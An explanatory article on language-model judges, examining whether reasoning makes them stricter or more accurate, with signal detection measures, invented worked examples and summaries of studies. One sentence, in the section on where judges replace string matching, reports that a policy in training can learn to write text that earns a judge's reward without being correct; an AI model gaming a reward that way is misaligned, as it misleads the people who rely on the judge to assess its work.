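# How reasoning changes the leniency and accuracy of language-model judges

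## What a language-model judge does, and what it means for it to reason

A language-model judge is a language model that assesses another system's answer. It receives a question, the answer and some instructions, and it returns a verdict, a score or a preference. Researchers and developers use these judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because simple string-matching programs reject many correct answers. A judge can return its verdict straight away or write out some reasoning first. Reasoning seems likely to improve the verdict, but it might also make the judge stricter, so that it rejects more correct answers as well as more wrong ones. The evidence on whether it does is mixed.

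The answer under assessment is the candidate answer. Often the judge also sees a reference answer, which is a known correct answer for comparison.

### Judging formats

In the simplest format, the judge receives one candidate answer and accepts or rejects it. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) gave a range of judge models questions from the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, each with reference answers and a candidate answer, and instructed them to reply with one word, "correct" or "incorrect". Other judges score a candidate on a scale or choose between two candidates. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote one prompt for scoring an answer from 1 to 10 and another for choosing a winner or declaring a tie. Pairwise comparison scales poorly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of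 systems compared, while absolute scores may shift when the judge model changes.

Pairwise tests measure a judge's accuracy but show little about its leniency, because a judge that must pick the better of two answers always favours one and rejects the other. A judge that gives scores, or that accepts or rejects single answers, can be lenient or strict with all of them.

A reference answer changes the task from solving a problem to comparing two texts. Without one, the judge has to work out what is right, and the candidate answer can mislead it. Zheng and colleagues describe GPT-4 comparing two answers to an arithmetic problem about the price of some books. When asked to solve the problem on its own, GPT-4 reached the right total, $280. As a judge, it endorsed a candidate's answer of $295 and wrote out an addition that wrongly came to $295. As a remedy, they had the model solve the problem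 separately, then showed it its own solution as the reference. This is a looser use of the word "reference", since nobody had checked that solution. Published references contain errors too. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty answer checkers, 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, are wrong.

### Where judges replace string matching

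Judges are mainly used to grade free-form answers on benchmarks and to supply rewards in reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model under training (the policy) writes answers, the judge assesses them, and the training makes well-rewarded answers more likely. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) used the same model-based verifier both to provide the training signal and to grade the benchmark.

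An alternative that takes less compute is a program that accepts an answer only if it matches the reference exactly, or after some tidying of notation. Such programs rarely accept a wrong answer, but they reject many correct ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) gives a typical example. The correct probability was 448/15625, and the exact-match checker rejected the model's equal answer of 0.028672 because it was not written as a fraction. On TriviaQA, where human graders almost always agreed with one another, Thakur and colleagues found that exact matching fell 26 percentage points short of the human level of agreement.

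How much this matters depends on the kind of answer. In *Checking the Checkers*, the recall of rule-based checkers, the share of correct answers they accept, averaged 0.86 to 0.93 in mathematics but was only 0.35 to 0.58 on general science questions. *TinyV* (2025) found that 38.5% of 226,000 responses that a rule-based verifier had marked wrong were correct, mostly with differences of language, formatting or notation. The study counted a response as correct when two language models agreed that it was, so this figure itself depends on language-model judges. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* compared the two kinds of checker as sources of reward and found that the choice made little difference when the training answers were numbers and simple expressions, but a large difference when they were complex mathematical objects.

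A language-model judge's flexibility also causes errors. In the examples in *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), a strict script rejected the formula f(x) = 2x because the candidate had put it in a box. OpenAI's o3, acting as judge, accepted the formula, but in another example it gave credit for a set of solutions that was only partly right. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that model-based verifiers were more accurate than rules on fixed test sets but easier to exploit in training, where a policy can learn to write text that earns the reward without being correct.

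### What "reasoning" can mean

A direct verdict is one the judge gives without writing any reasoning first. Judge reasoning is text the judge writes before its verdict, either because the prompt asks for it or because developers trained the model to produce it. Researchers also use "reasoning", "chain of thought" and "explanation" for several other things, some of which cannot affect the verdict in the same way.

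The most common way to make a judge reason is to tell it in the prompt to think step by step. *xFinder* (2024) includes both a prompt of this kind and a plainer alternative. The step-by-step prompt has the judge read the question, review the reference answer and compare the candidate with it. The plainer one asks for "correct" or "incorrect" on the first line and a brief explanation underneath. Prompts that put the reasoning first also vary a good deal in how much work they require. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) asked only for a brief explanation before the judgment. The Arena-Hard judge, one of those tested in *JudgeBench* (2024), must write its own answer to the question and analyse both candidates before choosing. A result for one of these prompts may not hold for the other.

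An explanation written after the verdict cannot have influenced it, because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends only on the text before it. Prompts that put the verdict first are still in use. For example, *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute* (2026) had GPT-4o put two scores on the first line and explain them on the next.

The *request* for an explanation can still affect the score, because the judge reads it in the prompt before scoring. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, measured this with ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) on human-rated summaries. When the model gave only a score for coherence, its scores correlated with the human ones at 0.344. The correlation was 0.557 when it gave the score and then explained it, and 0.635 when it wrote an analysis first. Across all the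 qualities they tested, Chiang and Lee found neither order clearly better. They suggest that a model that has been asked to explain its rating tends to give one that is easy to explain, and that such ratings are closer to human ones. This mechanism is a guess, but the result means that a change in verdicts under an "explain" prompt doesn't prove that written reasoning caused it.

The same caution applies to requests to explain and repair. Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, had judges decide whether a program met its written requirements. One prompt asked for yes or no, another added an explanation, and the longest added a corrected program as well. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, used the same three levels on more models. The verdict comes first at every level. The longest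 prompt also treats the two verdicts unequally, since a "no" obliges the judge to find a fault and mend it while a "yes" ends the job. Jin and Chen describe their results in terms of added reasoning steps, but what they varied was the work that the judge expected to do after its verdict. (The 2025 paper also tried two prompts that do put analysis before the verdict.)

In G-Eval, a scoring method from 2023, a model first expands the grading criteria into a list of evaluation steps. The judge receives this list in its prompt and returns only a score. G-Eval's name for this procedure is "auto chain-of-thought", although the judge writes nothing about the particular candidate before scoring it. Chiang and Lee found that the steps gave no consistent benefit and often only paraphrased the instructions.

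Other models, such as o3, are trained to reason. Developers use reinforcement learning to get them to write long stretches of working before they answer, whatever the prompt says. Telling such a model to put its verdict first therefore doesn't guarantee a direct verdict, because the working comes before the visible reply. Comparing it with an ordinary model is also a poor test of reasoning, as the two usually differ in size, data and training too. Some models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3 models, allow a cleaner comparison because they have a thinking mode, a switch that turns the trained-in reasoning on or off while all else stays the same. Reasoning effort is a setting, typically low, medium or high, that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. An experiment that varies only the effort compares more reasoning with less and may include no direct verdicts.

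Reasoning here means text that the judge writes. The candidate answer may also contain reasoning, such as a worked solution or a proof, and whoever sets up the judge decides whether to show the judge that reasoning or only the final answer. A judge can read pages of a candidate's reasoning and still give a direct verdict. How the candidate's reasoning affects the verdict is a separate issue.

### The four outcomes of a verdict

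When a judge accepts or rejects a single answer, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate answer is correct | correct acceptance | false rejection |
| Candidate answer is wrong | false acceptance | correct rejection |

Two rates follow from the table:

- false rejection rate = false rejections ÷ all correct candidate answers
- false acceptance rate = false acceptances ÷ all wrong candidate answers

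We need both the false acceptance rate and the false rejection rate because two judges can make a similar number of mistakes while one is too lenient and the other too strict. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) reports a manual check of 100 mathematics gradings per judge. Gemma-2-27b had a false acceptance rate of 15% and never rejected a correct answer. GPT-4o had a false rejection rate of 10% and never accepted a wrong one. All of these errors concerned units of measurement. With both rates, we can separate a judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (its discrimination) from how readily it accepts answers (its criterion).

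A verifier's error rate depends on the denominator. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* reports that a rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 of 500 answers and wrongly accepted none, while a language-model verifier wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168. The paper gives these counts as shares of all 500 answers, so the checker's 52 wrong rejections are reported as 10.4%. If, hypothetically, 300 of the answers were correct, the false rejection rate as a share of correct answers would be 17.3%.

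Papers can use "false negative" for opposite mistakes, so their false negative rates may not be comparable. Jin and Chen, like most work on answer checking, use the term for a correct answer that the judge rejects, which in their case is a correct program. In *When Verification Fails* (2026), the verifier's task is to detect errors, so a "positive" is a detected error and a "false negative" is a wrong solution that the verifier accepts. It also counts the rejection of a wrong solution as a false positive if the verifier gave an invalid reason.

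Both rates also depend on human-assigned labels, which can be wrong. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) examined cases where a verifier rejected a proof labelled correct. With the strongest models, a large share of these rejections pointed to serious errors that the annotators had missed, while smaller models produced many baseless objections. A judge that looks too strict may therefore be more accurate than the labels, and the only way to tell is to read the individual cases.

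Reasoning could cause a false rejection, as in this invented example. The question is who wrote *Frankenstein*. The reference answer is "Mary Shelley", and the candidate answer is "Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley", a fuller form of the same name. A judge giving a direct verdict accepts it. Another judge first lists the discrepancies. It notes that the candidate contains a name that the reference lacks, and that Mary Wollstonecraft was a different writer, Shelley's mother, who died before the novel appeared. All of this is true, but the judge wrongly concludes that the candidate has mixed up two people and rejects a correct answer. If the candidate had been just "Mary Wollstonecraft", the same list would have led to the right verdict, and a judge giving a direct verdict might have accepted the wrong answer.

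*SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, found that its three best judges sometimes rejected correct mathematical solutions that used uncommon notation or unusual derivations. But in about 60 to 65% of their errors, these judges accepted a wrong answer.

### Early advice on reasoning judges

The recommendation that judges should reason dates from 2023, and the first evidence for it was thin. Zheng and colleagues took ten mathematics questions, showed GPT-4 two answers to each in both orders, and counted how often it called a wrong answer correct. It did so in 14 of 20 cases with the default prompt, in 6 when it had to solve the problem itself first, and in 3 when it was given a separately generated reference solution. The default prompt already asked for a short explanation before the verdict, so the test compared two amounts of reasoning. It also counted only false acceptances,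 so it did not measure whether GPT-4 had begun to reject more correct answers. Later that year, Chiang and Lee advised always asking ChatGPT to explain or analyse when it rates. In 2024, a comparison of many evaluation protocols, cited in Wang and colleagues' review of earlier work, found that chain of thought can make judges worse. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists chain of thought among twelve possible judge biases because a judge's results may differ with and without it.

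## Measuring leniency separately from accuracy

A judge's accuracy is the share of its verdicts that are right. A false rejection and a false acceptance lower it by the same amount, so two judges can have the same accuracy and give very different grades. In an invented example used through the rest of this section, two judges grade 1,000 candidate answers, of which 700 are correct. Judge A accepts 95% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Judge B accepts 85% of the correct answers and 15% of the wrong ones.

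| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptances | 665 | 595 |
| False rejections | 35 | 105 |
| False acceptances | 120 | 45 |
| Correct rejections | 180 | 255 |
| Accuracy | 84.5% | 85.0% |
| Measured pass rate | 78.5% | 64.0% |

Judges A and B are almost equally accurate, but Judge B rejects three times as many correct answers, and its pass rate for the same 1,000 answers is 14.5 points lower. The true pass rate is 70%, so A passes too many answers and B too few. If Judge A were a model giving direct verdicts and Judge B were the same model reasoning first, readers of a study that reported only accuracy would conclude that reasoning had made no difference.

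A real judge's leniency can also change with little change in its accuracy. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, had 14 models judge answers to questions about images, with and without an explanation attached. Plausible explanations reduced the share of wrong answers that the judges rejected by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points, depending on the type of explanation. Accuracy fell by less than 2 points, because the judges also rejected fewer correct answers. One judge, Gemma 3-27B, became more accurate even though it caught fewer wrong answers. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), accuracy averaged 96.5%, but on one subset of items some judges' errors were all false acceptances and others' were all false rejections. Because accuracy doesn't separate these two kinds of error, *OSReward* (2026) plots judges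 on two axes, one for successes recognised and one for failures caught.

### Discrimination and criterion

Signal detection theory separates how well a judge tells correct answers from wrong ones and how readily it accepts answers in general. Psychologists developed it to study perception, for example whether a person can tell that a faint light is there. In the theory, each candidate answer gives the judge some amount of evidence that the answer is correct. Correct answers give more evidence on average, but the two groups overlap, and the judge accepts any answer whose evidence exceeds a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to a model's decisions about when to act, describes d' as the distance between the two groups in units of their spread, and c as the position of the threshold relative to their midpoint. For a judge, the formulas are:

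- d' = z(share of correct answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)
- c = −½ × [z(share of correct answers accepted) + z(share of wrong answers accepted)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.85) is 1.04 and z(0.15) is −1.04. The value of c is positive when the judge is strict and negative when it is lenient. The formulas assume that the evidence follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups.

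For Judge A, z(0.95) is 1.645 and z(0.40) is −0.253, which gives a d' of 1.90 and a c of −0.70. For Judge B, d' is 2.07 and c is 0. Judge B is therefore slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones (higher d') and much stricter (higher c).

Moving the threshold changes accuracy even when discrimination stays the same. If Judge B kept its d' of 2.07 but used Judge A's lenient threshold, it would accept about 96% of the correct answers and 37% of the wrong ones, and its accuracy would rise from 85.0% to 86.1%. A small change in accuracy after a judge starts to reason could also come from a shift in its threshold.

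A higher c doesn't always mean more false rejections. Suppose Judge A still accepted 95% of the correct answers but cut its acceptance of wrong ones from 40% to 10%. Its d' would rise to 2.93 and its c from −0.70 to −0.18. The judge would be stricter as measured by c, but its false rejection rate would still be 5%. Showing that reasoning makes judges reject more correct answers therefore requires the false rejection rate, not just c.

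The sign convention for c also varies between papers. Cai and colleagues treat acceptance as the positive response, so a lower c means more lenient, whereas *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) treats rejection as the positive response, so a lower c means stricter. In the latter study, five models checked an assistant's restaurant recommendations, and the experiment varied how much detail the assistant appeared to give about its own checking. Between no account and the most detailed one, the models' accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70 and c fell from −0.94 to −1.58. Under the convention used here, c rose from 0.94 to 1.58, meaning the models became stricter. The sign of d' is the same under both conventions.

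Neither measure can be calculated when a judge makes no errors of one kind, because z is infinite at 0 and 1. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the count of acceptances and 1 to the number of answers before dividing. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) takes it from Stanislaw and Todorov's *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (1999). The corrected z depends on the sample size. It is 2.33 for a judge that accepts all of 50 correct answers and 3.09 for one that accepts all of 500.

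For the restaurant experiment, Chen and colleagues report that d' barely changed (2.42 without an account, 2.68 with the most elaborate one) and conclude that the whole drop in accuracy came from a shift in the criterion. But the judges missed only 1.4% of the planted errors without an account and none with a detailed one, a difference of about four verdicts in 285. With so few misses, the experiment could hardly have detected a change in discrimination. The rise in false rejections, from 39% to 60% of correct recommendations, is much better supported.

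### The base rate decides which judge looks more accurate

Judge A and Judge B are nearly level on accuracy only because 70% of the answers are correct. Accuracy averages a judge's performance on correct and wrong answers, weighted by how many there are of each. The lenient judge would score higher if nearly all the answers were correct, because accuracy would then depend mostly on false rejections, and the strict judge would score higher if most answers were wrong.

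| Share of answers that are correct | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B | Cohen's kappa of A | Cohen's kappa of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91.5% | 85.0% | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 70% | 84.5% | 85.0% | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 74.0% | 85.0% | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The two judges are equally accurate when 0.95p + 0.60(1 − p) = 0.85, which gives a base rate p of about 71%. Judge B's accuracy is 85% at every base rate because it is equally accurate on both kinds of answer.

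If reasoning turned Judge A into Judge B, measured accuracy would fall by 6.5 points in a study of a strong model's answers, 90% of them correct, but rise by 11 points in a study of a weaker model's answers, 40% of them correct. Both results would be correct for their own data, even though the judge had changed in the same way. This could explain some of the disagreement between published results on reasoning judges, but readers can't check unless the papers give the base rate or both error rates.

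*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends a measure that doesn't depend on the base rate. Youden's J is the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted. Balanced accuracy is the unweighted average of the judge's accuracy on the two groups, which equals (J + 1)/2. Judge A has a J of 0.55 and a balanced accuracy of 77.5%, and Judge B has a J of 0.70 and a balanced accuracy of 85%. J is useful in practice because it shows how much a judge shrinks the gap between two systems. If one system is truly 10 points better than another, Judge A's verdicts will on average put it 5.5 points ahead and Judge B's 7 points.

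Collot and colleagues show the problem with accuracy by comparing two judges that look for safety violations in 1,000 responses, 8.3% of which contain one. The first judge catches 76% of the violations and correctly clears 85% of the harmless responses. The second catches 57% and clears 92%. The second has higher accuracy (0.90 versus 0.85) because most responses are harmless, but the first has higher balanced accuracy (0.81 versus 0.75). In a simulation of 100,000 such choices, selecting the judge with the highest balanced accuracy gave the best judge for ranking models in 75.2% of cases, compared with 67.5% for ordinary accuracy.

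J and d' can disagree, though, as they do in another of Collot and colleagues' cases, where judges check whether responses comply with a format. One judge correctly flags 50 of the 200 responses that it should flag and wrongly flags 20 of the other 800. Another correctly flags 40 and wrongly flags none. J is slightly higher for the first judge (0.225 against 0.20), and Collot and colleagues call it the better one. But d', with the correction for extreme rates, is about 1.3 for the first and 2.4 for the second. J measures each judge's performance at its present threshold, while d' predicts how the judges would compare if their thresholds were moved. Here that prediction depends heavily on the bell-curve assumption, because both judges flag so few responses. Publishing the four counts is safest, because readers can calculate either measure from them.

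J also doesn't measure leniency. A judge that accepts 85% of correct answers and 15% of wrong ones has the same J as a judge that accepts 99% and 29%.

### A simpler model of leniency

In their study of trivia grading, Thakur and colleagues proposed a different way of separating ability and leniency. In their model, a judge gives the true verdict with probability Pc. The rest of the time it guesses, and says "correct" with probability P+ whatever the answer is. A correct answer can therefore win acceptance in two ways, by a true verdict or by a lucky guess, while a wrong answer can win it only by a guess:

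- share of correct answers accepted = Pc + (1 − Pc) × P+
- share of wrong answers accepted = (1 − Pc) × P+

Subtracting the second line from the first gives Pc, which is therefore the same quantity as Youden's J. Dividing the second line by 1 − Pc gives P+, which is the false acceptance rate divided by the sum of the two error rates. A P+ of 0.5 means that the judge errs at the same rate on correct and wrong answers. For Judge A, Pc is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 and P+ is 0.40/0.45 = 0.89. For Judge B, Pc is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70 and P+ is 0.15/0.30 = 0.50.

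Thakur and colleagues derive these formulas in an appendix and reach the same result, but two details could mislead readers. Their "true positive rate" is a share of all answers, so it has to be divided by the base rate to give the usual one. The text also mistakenly gives the chance that a guess correctly rejects a wrong answer as 1 − Pc, instead of the 1 − P+ used in the equation.

Pc and d' assume different models of how a judge decides. In the guessing model, a judge can become more lenient without any change in Pc, but in signal detection theory, moving the threshold changes Pc even though d' stays the same. For example, Judge B would have a Pc of 0.59 instead of 0.70 if it had Judge A's threshold. Under that theory, most of the gap in Pc between A and B comes from A's leniency. A fall in Pc when a judge starts to reason would therefore not by itself prove that the judge had become worse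 at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The paper's estimates for particular judges are out of date, since the models were GPT-4 Turbo and open models such as Llama 2 and Llama 3, all giving one-word verdicts. P+ was between 0.69 and 0.99 for ten of the eleven judges, which Thakur and colleagues interpreted as a general tendency to say "correct" when in doubt. This tendency did not always inflate grades. GPT-4 Turbo had a P+ of 0.69, yet it gave seven of the nine models it graded lower scores than the human graders did. This is because a judge's measured pass rate exceeds the true one only when P+ is greater than the share of answers that are correct, which was about 70% on average.

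By the same rule, the eleventh estimate looks wrong. JudgeLM, a small model trained for judging, has a listed P+ of 0.19, which would make it very strict. At least 56% of each model's answers were correct, so a judge that strict should have marked all nine models down, but the paper's score table shows that JudgeLM marked eight of them up.

### What the other common measures miss

Many studies of judges report none of these quantities. The simplest substitute is the shift in the average score, such as how far a judge's mean grade lies above or below the human mean. It shows the net effect of the errors but not how many there are. A judge with 100 false acceptances and 100 false rejections would reproduce the true pass rate exactly. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) found a similar pattern in Grok 4.3, which scored well above the human experts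 in some cases and well below them in others, so its average error was small. A drop in the average score when a judge reasons is also ambiguous, because the judge may be accepting fewer wrong answers or rejecting more good ones. Judge A's pass rate fell from 78.5% to 69.5% entirely because it cut its acceptance of wrong answers to 10%.

Agreement with human graders is the same as accuracy if the human labels are right, and it has the same limitation. Thakur and colleagues found judges that agreed with humans on more than 90% of answers but still gave scores over 10 points away from the human ones. They preferred Scott's pi, which, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for the agreement two graders would reach by chance. Such measures separate weak judges from strong ones better than raw agreement does. But they don't show the direction of a judge's errors, so a kappa of 0.6 could belong to a lenient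 judge or a strict one. They also change with the base rate. In the table above, kappa ranks Judge A first when 90% of the answers are correct and Judge B first at the other two base rates.

Pairwise accuracy does not measure leniency, because the judge compares the evidence for two answers without applying a threshold. Under the bell-curve assumption, Judge A would pick the correct answer about 91% of the time and Judge B about 93%. These figures would stay the same if either judge became more lenient or stricter with single answers. A pairwise benchmark can still test whether reasoning improves discrimination.

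Measuring leniency in scores on a scale requires a different method because there is no single accept-or-reject line. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses a many-facet Rasch model, a statistical model from educational testing. It treats each rating as the joint result of the text's quality, the rater's severity and the criterion being rated, and estimates the effect of each separately. The study applied it to 17 open-weight judges scoring news summaries from 1 to 5. Severity is estimated relative to the other raters, so this method can't show whether the whole panel is lenient.

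### Testing a judge on answers with known truth

All the measures that separate leniency from ability require knowing which answers are correct. To avoid faulty labels, Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, constructed 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten claims that a full answer would make. Zhu built each answer from a random subset of these claims, so it was known in advance which ones the answer contained. Zhu usually replaced a missing claim with a distractor, a sentence on the same subject that said something else. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, answered yes or no for each checklist item.

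The judge was wrong on 4.72% of items. When a claim was missing from an answer, the judge credited it 10.4% of the time, and when a claim was present, the judge overlooked it 0.1% of the time, so 84 of its 85 errors must have been false acceptances. On average, it gave an answer 0.46 checklist points too many. In one case, it credited an explanation of how a refrigerator works for mentioning an expansion valve, which the answer never did. For the same answer, it correctly rejected a distractor that had the heat flowing the wrong way.

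Three of the 13 questions that could be scored accounted for 46 of the 85 errors, and five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25. Some of what looks like general leniency in the judge may therefore come from a few badly worded lines, which the overall rates can't show.

Zhu's main argument concerns statistics that need no labels. The best known, KR-20, comes from classical test theory and measures whether someone who gets one test item right is likely to get others right. Evaluators have begun to use such statistics to describe how reliable a judge is. KR-20 was 0.5223 when computed from the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 when computed from the true verdicts, so it did not reflect the judge's leniency or its errors on nearly one item in twenty. In simulations with the error rate held at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers varied in quality.

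The other two statistics had similar faults. The dependability index came out between 0.54 and 0.68 for a scorer that never erred, so it isn't the probability that a pass-or-fail decision is right, though it looks like it. Livingston–Lewis accuracy was only 0.75 to 0.85 for the same scorer, because it counts the choice of checklist items as a source of error. With only one judge and one prompt, none of the three statistics can separate the judge's errors from differences among the answers. Zhu recommends reporting the false acceptance and false rejection rates, both overall and for each checklist line.

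The study is better evidence about the statistics than about judges. It tested one model, with one run per answer. The claims appeared word for word in the answers, which made the task closer to spotting a sentence than to judging whether an explanation is right. Zhu excluded 30 of the 210 replies because they could not be read as ten clear verdicts. Counting every verdict in those replies as an error would raise the error rate from 4.72% to 18.3%.

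### What a clean test of reasoning needs

To isolate the effect of reasoning on a judge, an experimenter has to use the same model in both conditions and change only whether it reasons, which is easiest with a model that has a thinking mode. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) ran the same Qwen3-32B weights with thinking on and off, and found that unreadable replies occurred mostly with thinking on. Some grading programs count unreadable replies as rejections, which makes the reasoning judge look stricter than it is. Experimenters should therefore report the number of unreadable replies in each condition.

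A model may still do some reasoning when thinking is switched off. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) checks for this by examining what Qwen3 and DeepSeek models write before their answer when thinking is off. The amount of reasoning with thinking on also varies widely. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), it averaged 33 tokens per call for Claude and 2,639 for Qwen3.5, so turning thinking on was a very different treatment for the two models. Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, should be the same in both conditions. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found that temperature changes both discrimination and criterion in question answering. Users can't set the temperature on some models, so it is hard to guarantee that it matches.

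Both versions of the judge should grade the same candidate answers, with the same references and instructions. The set needs enough correct answers and enough wrong ones, because each error rate depends on only one of the groups. Cai and colleagues had 84 correct answers in their main set. With that many, the estimate for a single judge with a false rejection rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, which is as large as many of the effects worth detecting. Comparing the two versions' verdicts answer by answer helps, because it removes the variation caused by some answers being harder to judge than others.

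A single run is not enough because the same judge can give different verdicts on the same answer. Chen and colleagues ran every restaurant case three times. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 changed their decision in about 1% of cases, while MiniMax M2.5 did so in 16.8%. Repeated runs show how much of the difference between two conditions is noise. They do not add new test items, so Chen and colleagues used the 19 tasks rather than the 4,551 judgments as the unit of statistical analysis.

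The labels need checking too, because errors in them do not affect the two versions of the judge equally. Suppose that 35 of the 700 answers labelled correct in the invented example are in fact wrong. A judge that reasons carefully and rejects all 35 would be counted as making 35 false rejections, as many as Judge A made in total, even though those rejections were right. Cai and colleagues removed every question that GPT-5.4 got wrong or flagged as faulty. This removes many bad labels, but also hard questions, on which reasoning might matter most. A better check is to have people read the cases where the two versions disagree, without knowing which version gave which verdict.

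Measuring whether a judge's verdicts are consistent does not replace checking them against correct labels. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited scientific claims so that some changed only in style and others went further than their evidence. At a setting where seven judges kept 94.5% of their verdicts after the style edits, they changed only 31.9% after the edits that overstated the evidence. The study also offers a way to compare judges regardless of how lenient each one is, by collecting graded scores and applying the cut-off separately. In a reasoning experiment, applying many cut-offs would produce a curve for each condition, showing the share of correct answers accepted at every false acceptance rate. If the two curves coincide, reasoning has changed the judge's leniency but not its ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. If one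 curve is higher throughout, the judge in that condition is better at any level of leniency.

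## Whether reasoning makes judges more accurate

Few published comparisons of reasoning and direct judges meet all the conditions of a clean test, but several nearly do. Across these, reasoning consistently improves accuracy most when the judge chooses between two answers to a mathematics or coding problem. Results are mixed when the judge scores answers on a scale, and writing a short explanation before the score often makes the judge less accurate.

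### Choosing between two answers

The simplest test is to switch one model's thinking mode on and off. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) did this with three small Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They used RewardBench, a benchmark in which each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. Its four categories are ordinary chat, hard chat (comparisons that depend on subtle differences), safety, and reasoning, which here means mathematics and code. Each model judged every pair in both orders, with the same prompt in both modes. The sampling settings differed slightly, with a temperature of 0.7 without thinking and 0.6 with it.

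The table gives accuracy in per cent, first without thinking and then with it. The last column is the plain average of the four categories.

| Model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 64.0 → 83.0 | 44.5 → 46.6 | 47.8 → 48.1 | 51.5 → 70.3 | 51.9 → 62.0 |
| 1.7B | 86.5 → 93.0 | 46.6 → 60.1 | 71.6 → 71.7 | 65.8 → 86.9 | 67.6 → 77.9 |
| 4B | 95.1 → 96.1 | 60.1 → 78.8 | 84.2 → 87.7 | 77.1 → 96.1 | 79.1 → 89.7 |

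Thinking raised average accuracy by about 10 points at every model size. For the 4B model, the gain was 10.5 points for 1.82 times the computation. Giving the non-thinking judge seven worked examples added only 4.5 points and took 8.16 times the computation. Showing it a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet added about 6 points.

In Jayarao and colleagues' figures, turning thinking on helped most on ordinary chat at 0.6B and on reasoning at the two larger sizes, although they write that hard chat consistently shows the largest gap between the two modes. The 0.6B model scored below 50%, the level of random guessing, on hard chat and safety in both modes, so a model may need some minimum ability before thinking helps it there. That model failed to give a readable verdict on 13.9% of reasoning items with thinking on, against 7.5% with thinking off. The 4B model's rate was below 1% in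 both modes, so unreadable replies can't explain its gain.

Thinking can make some judgments worse even when average accuracy rises, so Jayarao and colleagues counted how often only one of the two modes was right. The percentages closely match the 4B model's accuracy in three of the four categories.

| Category | Both right | Both wrong | Only thinking right | Only non-thinking right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
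| Chat | 93.4% | 2.1% | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| Hard chat | 56.3% | 17.3% | 22.5% | 4.0% |
| Safety | 81.5% | 9.6% | 6.2% | 2.7% |
| Reasoning | 79.9% | 1.9% | 16.6% | 1.7% |

When verdicts with and without thinking differed on mathematics or code, the one with thinking was right about nine times in ten. In ordinary chat, it was right only about six times in ten. The accuracies implied by the disagreement counts match the main results except in the reasoning category, where the counts imply 81.6% without thinking and the main results give 77.1%. Thinking therefore raised accuracy in that category by either 15 or 19 points, depending on which figure is correct.

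In the safety category, written criteria helped the two larger models more than thinking did. A rubric that spelled out when a refusal is right raised the 4B model's accuracy from 84.2% to 95.3%, while thinking raised it only to 87.7%. Jayarao and colleagues' explanation is that safety judgments apply a policy, which a judge can't work out by reasoning. However, the rubric lowered the 0.6B model's accuracy to 44.0%.

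The 4B model's gains also held outside English. On a sample from a 23-language version of RewardBench, thinking raised average accuracy from 75.6% to 84.5%. Accuracy rose by 20 points in the reasoning category but did not improve in ordinary chat.

In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They used the benchmarks RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench, where half the questions test college-level knowledge. Reasoning again improved accuracy most in mathematics and coding. On safety and knowledge, it helped only a little and sometimes lowered accuracy.

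However, they prompted their non-reasoning judge to give a short explanation before its verdict, so the experiment compared long reasoning with brief reasoning. This may be one reason the gains were smaller. On the data for one of their experiments, reasoning raised accuracy from 70.0% to 78.4% for the 1.7B model, from 82.0% to 86.5% for the 4B and from 82.2% to 87.9% for the 8B. The 4B model's gain of 4.5 points is less than half of what Jayarao and colleagues found for a model of the same family and size, though the test items also differed.

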